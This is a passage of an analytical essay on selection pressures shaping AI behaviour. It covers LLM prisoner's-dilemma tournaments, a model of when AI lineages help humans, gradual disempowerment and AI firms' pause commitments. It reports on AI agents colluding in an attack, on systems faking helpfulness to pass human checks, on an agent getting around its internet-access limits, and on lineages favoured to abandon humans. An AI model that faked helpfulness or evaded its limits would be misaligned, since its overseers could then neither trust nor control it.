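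Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from the same three companies in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and defected more when a match was likely to end soon. OpenAI's models mostly kept cooperating and did badly among hostile opponents. In one tournament, each match had only a 25% chance of continuing after every round. Tit-for-tat needs a 50% chance to withstand players who always defect, so Google's models were the ones following the theory.

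All these models are now old, and the differences between companies may have changed. The experiments still suggest that the same selection pressure can produce generous or ruthless agents, depending on how developers trained them. They are weaker evidence about how agents will treat people. Millidge's conditions for cooperation could all hold among machines without making humans worth cooperating with, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were cooperating with each other.

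### When helping humans pays

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when this would be true.

In the model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that share their training and equipment. Each member either does something that benefits humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses all its resources to copy itself. Helping takes up a fraction c of the resources a member could have used for copying, so in most rounds it only reduces the number of copies the member makes. But in each round, with probability p, a shock such as a fault in shared software hits the whole lineage at once, and members survive only if somebody restores them. If humans mostly restore the members that helped them, helping acts as insurance against these shocks.

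The simplest case is one in which humans restore only the helpful members and the lineage cannot restore itself. If a share f of the lineage helps, a shock multiplies its size by fh, where h is the number of copies that humans restore for each helpful member. A normal round multiplies its size by m(1 − cf), where m is the number of copies an unhelpful member makes. Growth over many rounds depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

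p log(fh) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

Differentiating with respect to f and setting the result to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. If shocks hit 5% of rounds and helping costs 10%, selection favours lineages where half the members help. A lineage with no helpful members dies out at the first shock, while one where every member helps grows too slowly between shocks.

Humans also make mistakes, and machines may learn to repair themselves. Let s be the probability that humans restore a helpful member, and 1 − s the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. Let a be the lineage's capacity to restore its own members, as a fraction of what humans can do for them. The favoured share is then

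f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. With the same values of p and c, the formula gives:

| Human accuracy (s) | Self-repair (a) | Share of members that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 75% | 0 | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0% |

So dependence on humans is not enough, because humans also have to tell helpful machines from unhelpful ones. Rewards in normal times can achieve more than rescue after a disaster. If humans reward the right systems 90% of the time, a reward worth 12.5% of a system's normal output is enough for selection to favour lineages in which every member helps. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with human accuracy in place of relatedness. Such rewards are perhaps the best case for Heylighen's optimism, since people do pay for useful machines. But customers pay for what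 benefits them, while the model requires rewards for benefiting humans in general.

Lo and Zhao think selection may undermine both the machines' dependence on human help and the humans' accuracy. Once investing in self-repair gives more protection than earning human help, selection favours lineages that stop helping humans. Even if self-repair doesn't improve, each AI system gets less human help as the number of systems grows.

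Judging AI systems accurately takes effort, and as with the fish farmers' filters, everyone shares the benefit, including people who make no effort. Suppose checking AI systems takes 2 units of effort and helpful AI brings 4 units of benefit, a quarter of which reaches only the people who check. Those people gain 1 unit more than their neighbours but spend 2 on checking, so they end up worse off than their neighbours. Checking would be worthwhile if more than half of the benefit went only to those who check, but only once enough people were already doing it, because a few careful people cannot change which AI systems spread.

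The model seems too pessimistic on this point. It treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads or disappears over human generations. Real societies can pay inspectors out of taxes, and Ostrom's villages often paid for monitors without government help.

Humans may not survive even if some AI systems help them. Suppose that an unhelpful system does as much harm as a helpful one does good, and that these effects come to outweigh everything else in human life as AI systems multiply. More than half of the systems must then be helpful for the good to exceed the harm. In the fourth row of the table, selection favours a helpful share of only 31%. If the systems can also outgrow humans without human help, humans in this model eventually die out. Systems that cannot repair themselves at all are less dangerous, because they become more vulnerable to shocks as humans decline.

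Luck can also decide the outcome. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in the number and timing of shocks, machines became helpful enough within ten human generations in 52% of cases. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values at random, and the favoured share was high enough for human survival in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal output raised this to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has a record of how often such shocks occur.

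The model also shows a limit to domestication. Suppose that humans limit how many copies unhelpful systems make, but misjudge one system in ten. Helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, and faking helpfulness reduces them by 15%. Honest helpfulness is then the best strategy if the penalty for being judged unhelpful removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. A harsher penalty favours the fakes, because they always pass the test, while honest systems sometimes fail it.

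### When nobody needs people's work

Butler's reasoning about dependence applies to human institutions too. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that markets and states have served people partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, so they have a reason to pay and train them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse to fight or rebel. If AI systems take over this work, the incentive to treat people well weakens, even if no machine attacks anyone. Each replacement can look sensible, because a company or government that keeps employing people may fall behind one that doesn't. People who lose their income also lose some of the political influence they would need to protect it.

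Alexander's coffee planter would face the same change on one farm, because he would no longer need to please his pickers once he had a machine. A general strike would cost a country's rulers most of their income if human workers produced 60% of its output, but only 5% if machines produced 95%. In the second case, the rulers could probably ignore the strike.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this path to the point where people cannot afford what they need to survive. Economists often point out that people will always find some work, because trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything, but that work may not pay enough to live on. If a machine does an hour's work for 50p, few employers will pay a person much more. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, largely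 because tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply.

Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them. This example is encouraging but incomplete, because today's workers support pensions partly in the expectation of growing old themselves, and the government still needs those workers. People who own AI systems could also have those systems compete on their behalf, as the strategy-stealing assumption supposes, but this does nothing for people who own none.

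Countries that live on oil are probably the closest test of how governments behave when they depend little on taxing workers, because oil money can pay for their soldiers and officials. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If Norway is a guide, the institutions a country has when AI begins to replace its workers may matter a great deal.

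*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described a similar danger, for assuming that AI goes on improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. The assumption needs a defence, because a slow loss gives people time to react. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and societies have restrained new industries before, as with the factory laws. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people could prevent the outcome, but they think it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much new research. Countries that fear falling behind their rivals may find coordination and regulation especially hard.

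### Companies that would rather slow down together

AI companies already face this problem. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down.

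Competing AI companies still have some room for caution. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October because of safety test results. Like Alchian's firms, a leading company can survive without taking every possible advantage, though a pause gives its rivals time to catch up. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has nothing like the trade restrictions that made it costly for countries to stay out of the Montreal Protocol.
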